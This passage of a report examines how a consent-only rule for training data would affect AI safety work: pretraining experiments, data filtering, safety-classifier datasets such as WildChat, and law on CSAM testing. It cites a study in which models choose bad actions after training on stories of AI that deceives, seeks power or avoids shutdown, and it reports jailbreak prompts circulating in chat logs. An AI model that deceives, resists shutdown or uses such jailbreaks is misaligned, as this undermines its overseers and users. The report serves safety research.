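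Their theory concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity, and when there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

where each *v* is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means the concept stands at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it shares a direction with another. If toxicity overlapped heavily with, say, anger, pushing a model away from toxic language would also damage its ability to write about angry people.

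They first tested this on a tiny network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. The lowest possible average entanglement in such a network is √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. Common patterns had an entanglement of about 0.8. A rare pattern started out more entangled and approached that level as the network trained on more examples of it.

The larger models seemed to follow the same rule. The researchers trained simple classifiers called probes to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, one of the small units that make up a language model. In the model with 25% forum text, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on average, but more heads had very accurate probes, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

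Steering means shifting the activity of selected heads, here the 30 best, while the model writes. The researchers compared it with a prompt asking for respectful output, with fine-tuning on sample answers, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares models trained on no forum text with models trained on 10% forum text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Loss is the model's error in predicting ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

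| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
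| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained on forum text was more toxic than the model trained without it. After every treatment it was less toxic than the other model, although fine-tuning on sample answers made little difference. With steering, toxicity was lowest when forum text made up 10% of the training data. Toxicity rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the model trained without forum text.

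The figures for strong steering are the most impressive but partly misleading, because the forum-trained model also lost more general ability. Comparing rows with similar losses is fairer. The forum-trained model under medium steering (loss 2.85) was less toxic than the other model under strong steering (loss 2.88) on ToxiGen, at 8.2 versus 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RTP, at 14.3 versus 13.3. The DPO result is more convincing because toxicity fell sharply on both sets at almost equal loss.

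Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Under strong steering, 38.5% of 200 attacks succeeded against the forum-trained model and 46% against the other. The difference of 15 attacks could be chance.

### Training only on safe text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a consent-only corpus in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on the harmless pages alone. They then added other kinds of text step by step. After pretraining, they gave each model ordinary safety training, then a little more training on school mathematics. Harmless extra training like this often weakens safety behaviour, so they measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards.

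| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removing harmful pages alone made the model less safe. Safety improved when their subject matter was put back in another form. For example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Tagging harmful passages with warnings and steering the model away from output likely to carry such a tag cut the rate to 8.4%. The safer models did about as well on standard tests as one trained on the raw web.

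This recipe would be hard to follow under a consent-only rule. The rewritten pages, the refusals and the lessons were all made from harmful web text, which a developer has to copy and process before transforming. The US Senate bill would require consent for that copying and processing. A developer could use a model to generate harmful examples instead, but that model would have had to learn about such content from its own training data.

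Open corpora might still supply a partial substitute. The Common Pile's court decisions, for instance, describe threats and assaults in a context that makes clear they are wrong. Nobody has tested whether such accounts work as well as the rewritten pages.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better against technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list based on biology papers. In the strictest version, the team removed every match, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In another, a classifier reviewed the matches from the final phase of training, and the team restored those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

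The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, scored at about the level of guessing when they had to judge possible answers one at a time. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Harmless extra training quickly undid those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

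A filtered model could still answer dangerous questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as might happen if the model could search the web. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such passages prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such passages.

O'Brien and colleagues explain why their results conflict with the two earlier experiments by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model not trained on them can't reveal it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no special knowledge. A model can learn insults from ordinary words and novels, so removing the worst pages leaves it able to produce offensive text but worse at recognising it.

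Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested part of this explanation. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was 1/30. Filtering became more effective as models grew.

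Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained on data with words removed refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary questions. They suggest that it only had to distinguish words it had learned from words it had not. That distinction would not help a model recognize abuse, which consists mostly of familiar words used to hurt someone. It is also crude, since the filtered models had trouble telling one field of medicine from another.

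Private facts in training data affect what a model knows more than how it tends to behave. A model can refuse to gossip about a neighbour without knowing that she takes heart medication, so excluding such details from a corpus probably does little harm to safety.

A consent-only rule would therefore remove anonymous abuse, which may help a model recognise abuse, but largely keep scientific papers, which contain much of the dangerous know-how, because many have open licences. Rathi and Radford used the Common Pile's biomedical papers to teach their filtered models medicine again. A developer with permission for every document would still need to filter out dangerous knowledge.

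Filters can also leave some groups underrepresented. Arnett and colleagues cite research showing that blocking pornographic sites also removes text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. A biology filter is less likely to exclude a community's writing, but it can remove useful science.

### Larger tests in 2026

All these models were small. Li and colleagues trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens and O'Brien and colleagues on 550 billion, while large training runs use many trillions. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the forum experiment on a much larger model.

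*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of text about AI systems that deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down. Each model was asked to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on unfiltered text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%, while adding about 1% of invented stories about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Adding the same amount of text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

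After identical safety training, the model trained on the extra bad stories behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure makes a behaviour easier to correct. But they also found that some other ways of adding such stories did lasting harm. The model trained on the good stories still behaved best by far.

Evidence from image generators gives less support to the idea that some harmful training data can help. According to *No Safe Dose* (2026), the share of unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe training images, and removing those images did not noticeably reduce quality. Yet models trained without any unsafe images still produced some unsafe output, apparently by combining harmless elements. The rate was 23.1% for a version trained on real instead of synthetic images. Fine-tuning on only safe images made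 every version less safe.

Timing affects how much of this text a developer would have to license or commission. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports better results from starting safety interventions at the beginning of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. If they are right, a developer could train an existing model on a modest set of examples, and would need permission for far less text than a whole corpus contains.

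## Consented conversations for safety classifiers: WildChat

Developers need harmful text to train safety classifiers, however they source their pretraining data. Asking permission looks feasible because a classifier needs only thousands of examples, or at most a million or so, but many of the people developers would have to ask have sent abusive, sexual or dangerous messages. WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations whose users agreed to publication, suggests that some of these people will consent if they can stay anonymous and get something in return.

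### How developers train a classifier

A team first writes a policy that defines harmful text, usually as a list of categories such as threats, self-harm and weapons. It then gathers examples, and people or other models label each one as harmful or harmless. The classifier learns to predict the labels. It produces a score for each new message, and the team chooses the threshold above which its system blocks the message or sends it to a reviewer.

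The harmless examples matter too, because a classifier trained on data where "kill" appears only in threats may block a programmer who asks how to kill a process. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a safeguard for AI agents, therefore pairs each risky example with a harmless one in similar wording.

Two measures describe a classifier's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

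F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In a 2023 test, 84.3% of the requests that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged were harmful (its precision), but it caught only 11.7% of the harmful requests (its recall), so its F1 was about 21%.

### Why social media posts are not enough

That test comes from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether classifiers trained on older collections, mostly from social media, would work on requests to a chatbot. The researchers randomly sampled first messages to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, from two weeks in spring 2023. A moderation tool set aside about 60% of the messages as almost certainly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 messages, 7.1% were toxic. The researchers also labelled jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick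 a chatbot into breaking its rules, often with harmless-looking text.

The team then trained the same small model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat messages that were not in its training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (online comments) | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen (model-written statements) | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
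| RealToxicityPrompts (web sentences) | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of earlier chatbots) | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| Six older collections combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Training on ToxicChat's roughly 5,000 real chatbot requests produced a better classifier than training on collections up to ten times as large. Chatbot users ask questions and give instructions rather than stating their views as people do on social media, so a request for abuse may contain no abusive words. The classifier trained on ToxiGen did well at detecting jailbreaks only because it flagged so many messages, and four out of five of its flags were false. The comparison somewhat favours ToxicChat, since its training and test messages came from the same site in the same two weeks.

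Lin and colleagues describe the data as gathered with users' consent, but the demonstration site only notified users that it collected conversations and reserved the right to distribute them under an open licence. Under a consent-only rule, continuing to type after such a notice would not count as agreement.

### Free access in exchange for publication

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) asked users for consent more explicitly. From April 2023 they ran two free chatbots, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Visitors did not need an account, but before typing anything they had to accept an agreement that let the researchers collect their messages and technical details about their device, use this data for research and product development, and share it with third parties. A second window then asked them to confirm the statement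 "I agree that my data may be published or shared."

By May 2024 the team had 1,039,785 conversations to release, in 68 languages and from 204,736 IP addresses. About 53% of the exchanges were in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. The team scrambled the IP addresses and used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details.

Two automatic classifiers searched the conversations for toxic content. At least one flagged 10.46% of users' messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked some of the messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic.

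The next table compares WildChat with five other collections, using only OpenAI's moderation tool. The figure for LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a sample of 1,000 examples.

| Collection | Where the requests came from | Conversations | Toxic user messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts wrote them | 15,011 | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A model wrote them | 52,002 | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | Users chose to share their chats | 94,145 | 0.16% |
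| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 46,283 | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a chatbot site | 1,000,000 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot who agreed to publication | 1,039,785 | 6.05% |

The most useful lesson for a consent-only rule may be that consent in advance captured far more harmful material than sharing afterwards did, although the groups of users also differed. WildChat's users agreed before they knew what they would type, whereas people who choose conversations to share mostly choose clean ones. The gap may have narrowed since. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of publicly shared conversations with five newer chatbots, found toxic messages from users in 6.8–9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection method. This figure counts conversations rather than messages, so it is not directly comparable with the table.

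### What people agreed to show

Sexual content made up 88.5% of WildChat's toxic user messages. Much of it was probably fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 of the English conversations and found that over a third involved role play, fan fiction, erotica or making up stories.

Other kinds of harm are much rarer. The moderation tool flagged hate in 0.14% of exchanges and self-harm in 0.05%, or roughly 3,700 and 1,300 of the 2.64 million in the release. WildChat therefore provides strong evidence that people who want erotica from a chatbot will agree to publication, but only weak evidence about people who send threats. It provides almost none about people planning a serious crime, who would have good reason to go elsewhere.

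WildChat captured many jailbreaks. The seven most common jailbreak prompts appeared 9,845 times, many as exact copies of texts circulating on social media. One of them, used by 45 people, drew a toxic answer 71% of the time. Safety teams need such examples, but the users who pasted these prompts usually had not written them, so their consent did not cover the authors.

Zhao and colleagues expected their recruitment method to affect the results. Hugging Face attracts people who work in computing, links to the chatbot spread through certain Reddit communities, and anonymity may draw people who want to discuss things they would avoid on a site that knows their name. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in chatbot conversations, adds that this kind of free access may encourage people to bring sensitive or forbidden tasks. Others may have held back. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026)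 points out that users knew others would read their conversations, which may have changed what they wrote. A surplus of toxic requests helps in training a classifier but seriously distorts estimates of how often ordinary people misuse chatbots.

The chatbots attracted over a million conversations despite the consent screen, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how many visitors left when they saw it. Without that number, nobody can calculate a consent rate to compare with those from medicine.

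The collection is also somewhat useful for training capable models. The team fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on conversations collected up to July 2023, and it scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test of chatbot answers, compared with 6.26 for Meta's own chat version and 7.94 for GPT-3.5. But the answers in those conversations came from OpenAI's models, which had been trained on text without its authors' consent.

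### The larger release

A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the cleaned version holds 3.20 million conversations after the removal of 1.54 million toxic ones, so about 32% of the full collection was toxic. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 10.46%, which is a share of messages, because one toxic message can be enough to flag a long conversation.

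The larger release contains less new information than its size suggests. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had about 1.02 million English conversations after removing duplicates and overlaps with the first release, and a filter for frequently repeated phrases then removed three-quarters of them. They also found huge spikes in traffic late in the period, when programs were sending large numbers of requests built from the same template. The people running these programs had apparently found a free way to use GPT models for their own tasks.

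Hicke and Tomlinson also compared WildChat's users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and they warn that anything built from WildChat may not suit the average chatbot user. A classifier trained only on WildChat might therefore miss harmful requests phrased the way less experienced users would phrase them.

### Whether this consent would count

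WildChat users gave explicit consent before the team collected their conversations, but that consent would probably not be valid under the US Senate bill. Users had to agree to publication to use the chatbots, although answering questions does not require publishing the conversations, and the team could not name in advance everyone who would download the data. The consent may also not meet the GDPR's requirement that it be freely given.

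A version of WildChat that met these conditions would have to offer the chatbot to everyone and ask for the conversations separately. Many users would then have no reason to agree. The team had to pay for every answer, and had already suspended the GPT-4 service for several months in 2023 because it ran short of money.

Withdrawing consent works better. WildChat's creators have removed some users' conversations at their request. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how users explore stories with a chatbot, publishes only conversation IDs and its own labels. Other researchers fetch the text from the current official WildChat release, a method called "rehydration", so removed conversations do not reappear. The same study linked conversations that seemed to come from one person using several IP addresses. Users had agreed to publication, but few would have expected strangers to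 link their conversations this way.

### Paid writers

A developer can also hire people to write harmful requests. This option fits a consent-only rule most easily, because the writers sign contracts that can state how their work will be used and who will receive it. *WildGuard* (2024), an influential open classifier, was trained on 86,759 items drawn from existing annotator-written prompts, real conversations and invented requests. For *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM paid people to label 7,000 pairs of requests and answers. The requests came from an earlier collection in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour.

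Paid writers can cover categories that are rare in WildChat, such as hate and self-harm. But they have to imagine what harassers or fraudsters would type, without sharing their persistence or their reasons for hiding what they want. The work is also unpleasant. Lin and colleagues labelled ToxicChat themselves, partly to avoid passing users' private details to crowdworkers.

### Examples written by models

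Most recent classifiers depend heavily on synthetic examples, which language models write. The methods differ mainly in how much human text goes in.

- Alibaba's classifier has over 1.19 million training samples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its team collected a few starting prompts, or seeds, for each category of harm and had models write more like them. Other Qwen models supplied preliminary labels, which agreed with human labels at an F1 above 0.9.
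- The team behind *Libra* (2025), a Chinese-language classifier, trained first on synthetic requests and then on a smaller set of real-world data.
- *GLiGuard* (2026) reuses WildGuard's training data, with category labels for unsafe items from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.
- For a classifier that detects attempts to hijack a model's instructions, the team behind *Fence* (2026) took 500 harmless queries from a company's logs and had a model generate 500 unsafe ones.
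- *SingGuard-NSFA* begins with a stage that uses no seeds at all, only definitions of each risk.

Classifiers trained on synthetic data can work on real requests. Fence tested its classifiers only on real queries that people had labelled, 467 safe and 114 unsafe for the hijacking task. Even when the training examples came from simply prompting a language model, the hijacking classifier was 92% accurate, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries) of 0.86. Calling every query safe would have given 80% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 0.45. The test is narrow because all the queries went to one company's tool, and with only 114 unsafe examples, chance could have affected the scores.

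Researchers also still train classifiers on real requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (October 2026) describes three versions of a classifier, one of them trained on ToxicChat. It lists an F1 of 82.2 on ToxicChat's test for an older classifier built for that data, and at most 34.2 for Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attempts to manipulate a model rather than for harmful content in general. As in 2023, a classifier does well on the kind of message it was trained on.

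### Where the models learned to write abuse

Synthetic examples can still depend on text used without consent. The harasser and victim are invented, but the model that invents them learned what harassment looks like from text that people wrote. Ordinary models also tend to refuse to generate harmful examples, so some teams use models that don't. For *CHILLGuard* (2026), another Chinese-language classifier, the harmful data came from an "uncensored" model that other developers had built on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on web pages whose writers had not agreed to it.

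The labels are also circular when they come from Qwen models or GPT-4.1, because those models learned to classify harmful examples from the same kind of corpus. A developer that followed a consent-only rule throughout would need a generator and a labeller both trained only on consented text. Their training data would contain little abuse, and the experiments with forum text suggest that they might recognise it less well. Nobody appears to have built a classifier this way.

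The Senate bill would probably not treat an invented threat as covered data, as long as it identified no real person and did not imitate anyone's work. Liability would fall mainly on the company that trained the generator. A safety team that only used the generator would have collected nothing from the web, but a claimant could argue that the team aided and abetted the violation, and the bill has no safety exemption. A stricter law could ban the output of any model trained without consent. The Common Pile team voluntarily followed a similar rule when it excluded text written by models.

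Even under the milder reading, safety teams would have trouble getting examples, because they could use synthetic ones only as long as someone could still lawfully offer a model trained on enough abusive text to generate them.

### Flagged chats

AI companies can find examples of misuse in their own users' conversations, a source that outside researchers lack. Their terms give users some control over whether these conversations are used for training, with exceptions for safety.

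Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists three situations in which the company may use a consumer's chats to improve its models: the user has allowed it, the user has joined a testing programme, or a safety system has flagged the conversation for review. The third does not depend on the user's choice. Anthropic may use flagged conversations to improve its ability to detect violations, which includes training models for its Safeguards team. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, notes that the policy does not define precisely what leads to a flag.

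OpenAI does not state a comparable exception. Under its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI does not train on new conversations from users who opt out, but if they send feedback on an answer, it may train on the whole conversation. Opting out does not stop safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, dated June 2026, allows the company to monitor any content for misuse and to keep content it has banned. Where no legal duty applies, its legal basis for doing so is legitimate interest.

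| | Anthropic, consumer accounts | OpenAI, consumer accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user refuse training? | Yes | Yes, for new conversations |
| May the company train on a flagged chat anyway? | Yes, for models its Safeguards team uses | It states no such exception |
| Does feedback override a refusal? | Yes, feedback may be used for training | Yes, for the whole conversation |
| How long may it keep violating content? | Up to 2 years, and classification scores up to 7 | No fixed limit |

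The retention periods in the Anthropic column come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The company has also extended safety retention to some business customers whose contracts had ruled out storage. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since 9 June 2026 it has kept requests to its most capable models for 30 days, though some organisations can still use one of these model lines without retention. It argues that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Keeping requests differs from training on them, but both put safety ahead of the customer's preference.

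Anthropic's exception is in effect a private safety exemption from its own consent rule. It gives the company harmful requests from people who would have refused consent, which WildChat cannot provide. But the company writes the exemption and decides what to flag, and outside researchers cannot use the data. Flagging also biases the data, because a classifier trained on what existing systems flagged learns from their successes and false alarms but not their misses. The moderation tool in the 2023 test would have flagged only about one in nine toxic requests.

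Under the Senate bill, a company could argue that its product reasonably needs safety training. It would still have to get express consent to that specific use, and a sentence on a help page would not be enough.

### Datasets that disappear

Researchers outside the companies have long relied on examples of abuse from social media. Twitter's terms limited republishing posts, so many teams shared only post IDs and left others to download the text, much as *The Garden of Forking Prompts* does with WildChat. These collections tend to shrink as posts are deleted and accounts are suspended. In 2023 Twitter also ended free access to its data, and Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that many researchers used.

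Abusive posts probably disappear faster than others, because moderators remove them and authors delete posts they regret. Suppose a collection has 2,000 abusive posts and 8,000 ordinary ones, and each year it loses 25% of the abusive posts but only 5% of the ordinary ones. After three years, 844 abusive and 6,859 ordinary posts remain, and the abusive share has fallen from 20% to 11%. A team that downloaded the collection then would have less than half as many abusive posts, the examples that matter most, as a team that downloaded it at the start.

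People also withdraw consent by deleting their posts. A consent-only rule would give every author the right to remove a post from such a collection, including an author who deletes a threat to hide it. A private copy would preserve the evidence, but a law that requires continuing consent would forbid keeping it after the author deletes the post.

### The people the messages are about

WildChat's consent came from the people who typed the requests, not the people they wrote about. For example, a man who asked the chatbot to write a cruel letter to his former wife could agree to its publication without her consent. The team's software removed names and phone numbers, but such a letter can still identify her through her job, her town and the story of the marriage. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* acknowledges that the conversations often contain private or identifying information despite users'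 consent.

Victims of threats and stalking also hold some of the best data for a classifier, because they have whole sequences of messages and know which ones frightened them. But they also have the strongest claim to refuse, since they may reasonably not want strangers to read and label those messages. Removing the details that identify a victim may also remove what shows how serious a threat is, because a threat that names her street and her daughter's school is more serious than one that doesn't.

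Even if a stalking victim wanted to donate her stalker's messages to a safety team, the Senate bill would let the stalker refuse. A law could avoid this by accepting the recipient's consent for abusive messages, but someone would then have to decide who counts as the victim when two people accuse each other.

If a classifier can be trained mostly on synthetic examples, as in Fence, a few hundred real messages donated by victims may be enough to test it. Support organisations could ask for these, though victims who feel able to donate may have had different experiences from those who cannot bear to reread the messages.

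## Child sexual abuse material: testing by legal permission

Nobody can give valid consent to AI training on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos of children being sexually abused. A child cannot consent, and possessing such material is a crime in most countries. Even if an adult survivor wanted a safety team to use images of her own abuse, her consent would not make it lawful for the team to hold them. Safety work on this material therefore depends on legal permission.

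### What LAION-5B contained

LAION-5B, which is far larger than Sony's consented set, is a list of links to pictures on the web, so anyone who wants to train on the images has to download them. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the list, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. It found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. Parts of LAION-5B had already been used to train Stable Diffusion.

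The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries, so a developer who looked at 10,000 random images would have had roughly a 0.6% chance of seeing one.

The researchers relied on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or slightly altered copies. Organisations legally allowed to hold abuse images can share the images' hashes, so others can recognise a known image without having it. David Thiel, who worked on the study, told Tech Policy Press that the team could submit web addresses for scanning to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching service. Hashes cannot identify new images, so the team also searched for pictures similar to known ones and used classifiers.

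LAION, the organisation behind the list, took it down. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) reported that LAION republished the list in 2024 with thousands of links removed. These steps did not affect copies that developers had already downloaded. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford team wanted anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete that set or have it cleaned. The team also wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion.

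This case is one of the strongest arguments for a consent-only rule, because a corpus collected by permission would be very unlikely to include such images. An opt-out would not have helped, since the children did not control the websites. Asking only the rights holder would not have helped either, because the copyright in an abuse image usually belongs to whoever took it. The rule would have to require consent from the person pictured, and someone would have to check that consent, as Sony did when it looked for pictures of people other than the person consenting.

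Models trained on a clean corpus would still need testing, because image generators can combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. Offenders also fine-tune ordinary models on abuse images.

### Why a test can be a crime

When a chatbot writes a threat during red-teaming, the tester records the failure and the developer fixes it. But a tester who gets an image generator to produce CSAM has made an illegal image, and so risks prosecution exactly when the test finds a fault.

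Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to the UK's AI Security Institute, most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods instead (*Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

Testing is legally easier for intimate images of adults. A tester could probably ask adult volunteers to let a model alter their photographs, because the main offences depend on a lack of consent.

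### The UK's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the British government proposed to solve this by amending its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already contained a power to authorise tests, but only for investigating tools built to generate abuse images. The amendment extended the power to ordinary AI models and to other illegal material, including extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

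The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against a list of offences, but the act itself does not protect anyone who tests a model. The table combines the act with the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains the reasons for the power.

| Question | The UK scheme |
|---|---|
| Who may test? | Anyone the Secretary of State authorises, including civil servants |
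| What may they investigate? | Whether someone made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or could use it to do so |
| Who sets the conditions? | The regulations, or the Secretary of State |
| What if a tester breaks them? | The Secretary of State may suspend or withdraw permission if the regulations allow it, and the regulations may create offences punishable by a fine |
| Who pays? | The regulations may charge fees to recover the government's costs |
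| Does Parliament vote? | Yes, on the regulations, but not on each authorisation |
| When does the power end? | The act sets no end date |

The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, as possible testers. AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations and is working with the Home Office on the conditions, which are meant to stop images leaking, limit what testers may do and protect researchers' wellbeing.

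The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not seem to have used it. In late November, the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* listed one set of regulations under the act, on reporting intimate images. More than a year after the government announced its solution, testers still face the same legal risk as before the act, and they will until the testing regulations exist.

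The government left the details to regulations because it expects both AI and the list of suitable testers to keep changing. This gives ministers a great deal of control over who can examine a model. A university team that had criticised the government or a large developer would have no right to authorisation.

The defence also covers only tests of whether a technology can create illegal material, and work connected with those tests. It would probably not cover training a classifier on real abuse images, even though a test might show that such a classifier is needed as a safeguard.

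The act creates a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It had not come into force by August 2026. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) promises that the offence will not criminalise AI developers and says that the testing power can also cover organisations that need to possess such tools. People charged with the offence have a defence if they can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But they could use it only after being charged, whereas an authorised tester would know in advance what the law allowed.

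The IWF supports the testing power but argues in *AI-generated child sexual abuse* that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them", and it calls for compulsory checks before release. AISI points out that such checks cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people can download and run on their own computers.

The problem appears to be growing, although the figures are mixed. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material between January and October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. The number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period, which is possible because one report can cover many images. But the IWF (2026) has since found more images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

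### American law

American law is less settled than British law on images that show no real child. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on material that only appeared to show children, and Congress replaced it with a narrower law. The two countries still differ, and Gullon-Scott (2026) argues that an American ruling on AI-generated abuse images would not hold up under British law.

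Testers still face legal risk because federal law prohibits sexually explicit images of real children and altered images that appear to show an identifiable child. A model trained on photographs of real people might produce such an image without the tester intending it.

The United States does not seem to have a counterpart to the UK's authorised testers. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced the PROACTIV AI Data Act in 2025 to encourage developers to search their training data for known abuse images, with some protection from liability. The bill might have helped with a corpus like LAION-5B, but because it focuses on datasets, people who test a model's output would still be exposed to liability.

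### The EU's exemption for scanning messages

In 2021, the EU exempted this kind of safety work from a consent rule. The ePrivacy Directive generally forbids companies from intercepting private communications without users' consent. Regulation 2021/1232 suspended Articles 5(1) and 6(1) of the directive so that companies could voluntarily scan messages for CSAM, report it and remove it. According to Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* (2026), the exemption covered messaging, webmail and internet telephony.

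The exemption covered only processing that was strictly necessary for technology whose sole purpose was to find, remove and report this material or to detect the grooming of children. A company could not have used it to collect messages for training a chatbot, and probably not for training a general classifier of abusive language.

The exemption was meant to last only until the EU agreed on a permanent law. Legislators had extended it once, in 2024, and it was due to expire on 3 April 2026.

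| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | The European Commission proposed an extension to 3 April 2028 |
| 11 March 2026 | The European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a narrower extension, to 3 August 2027 |
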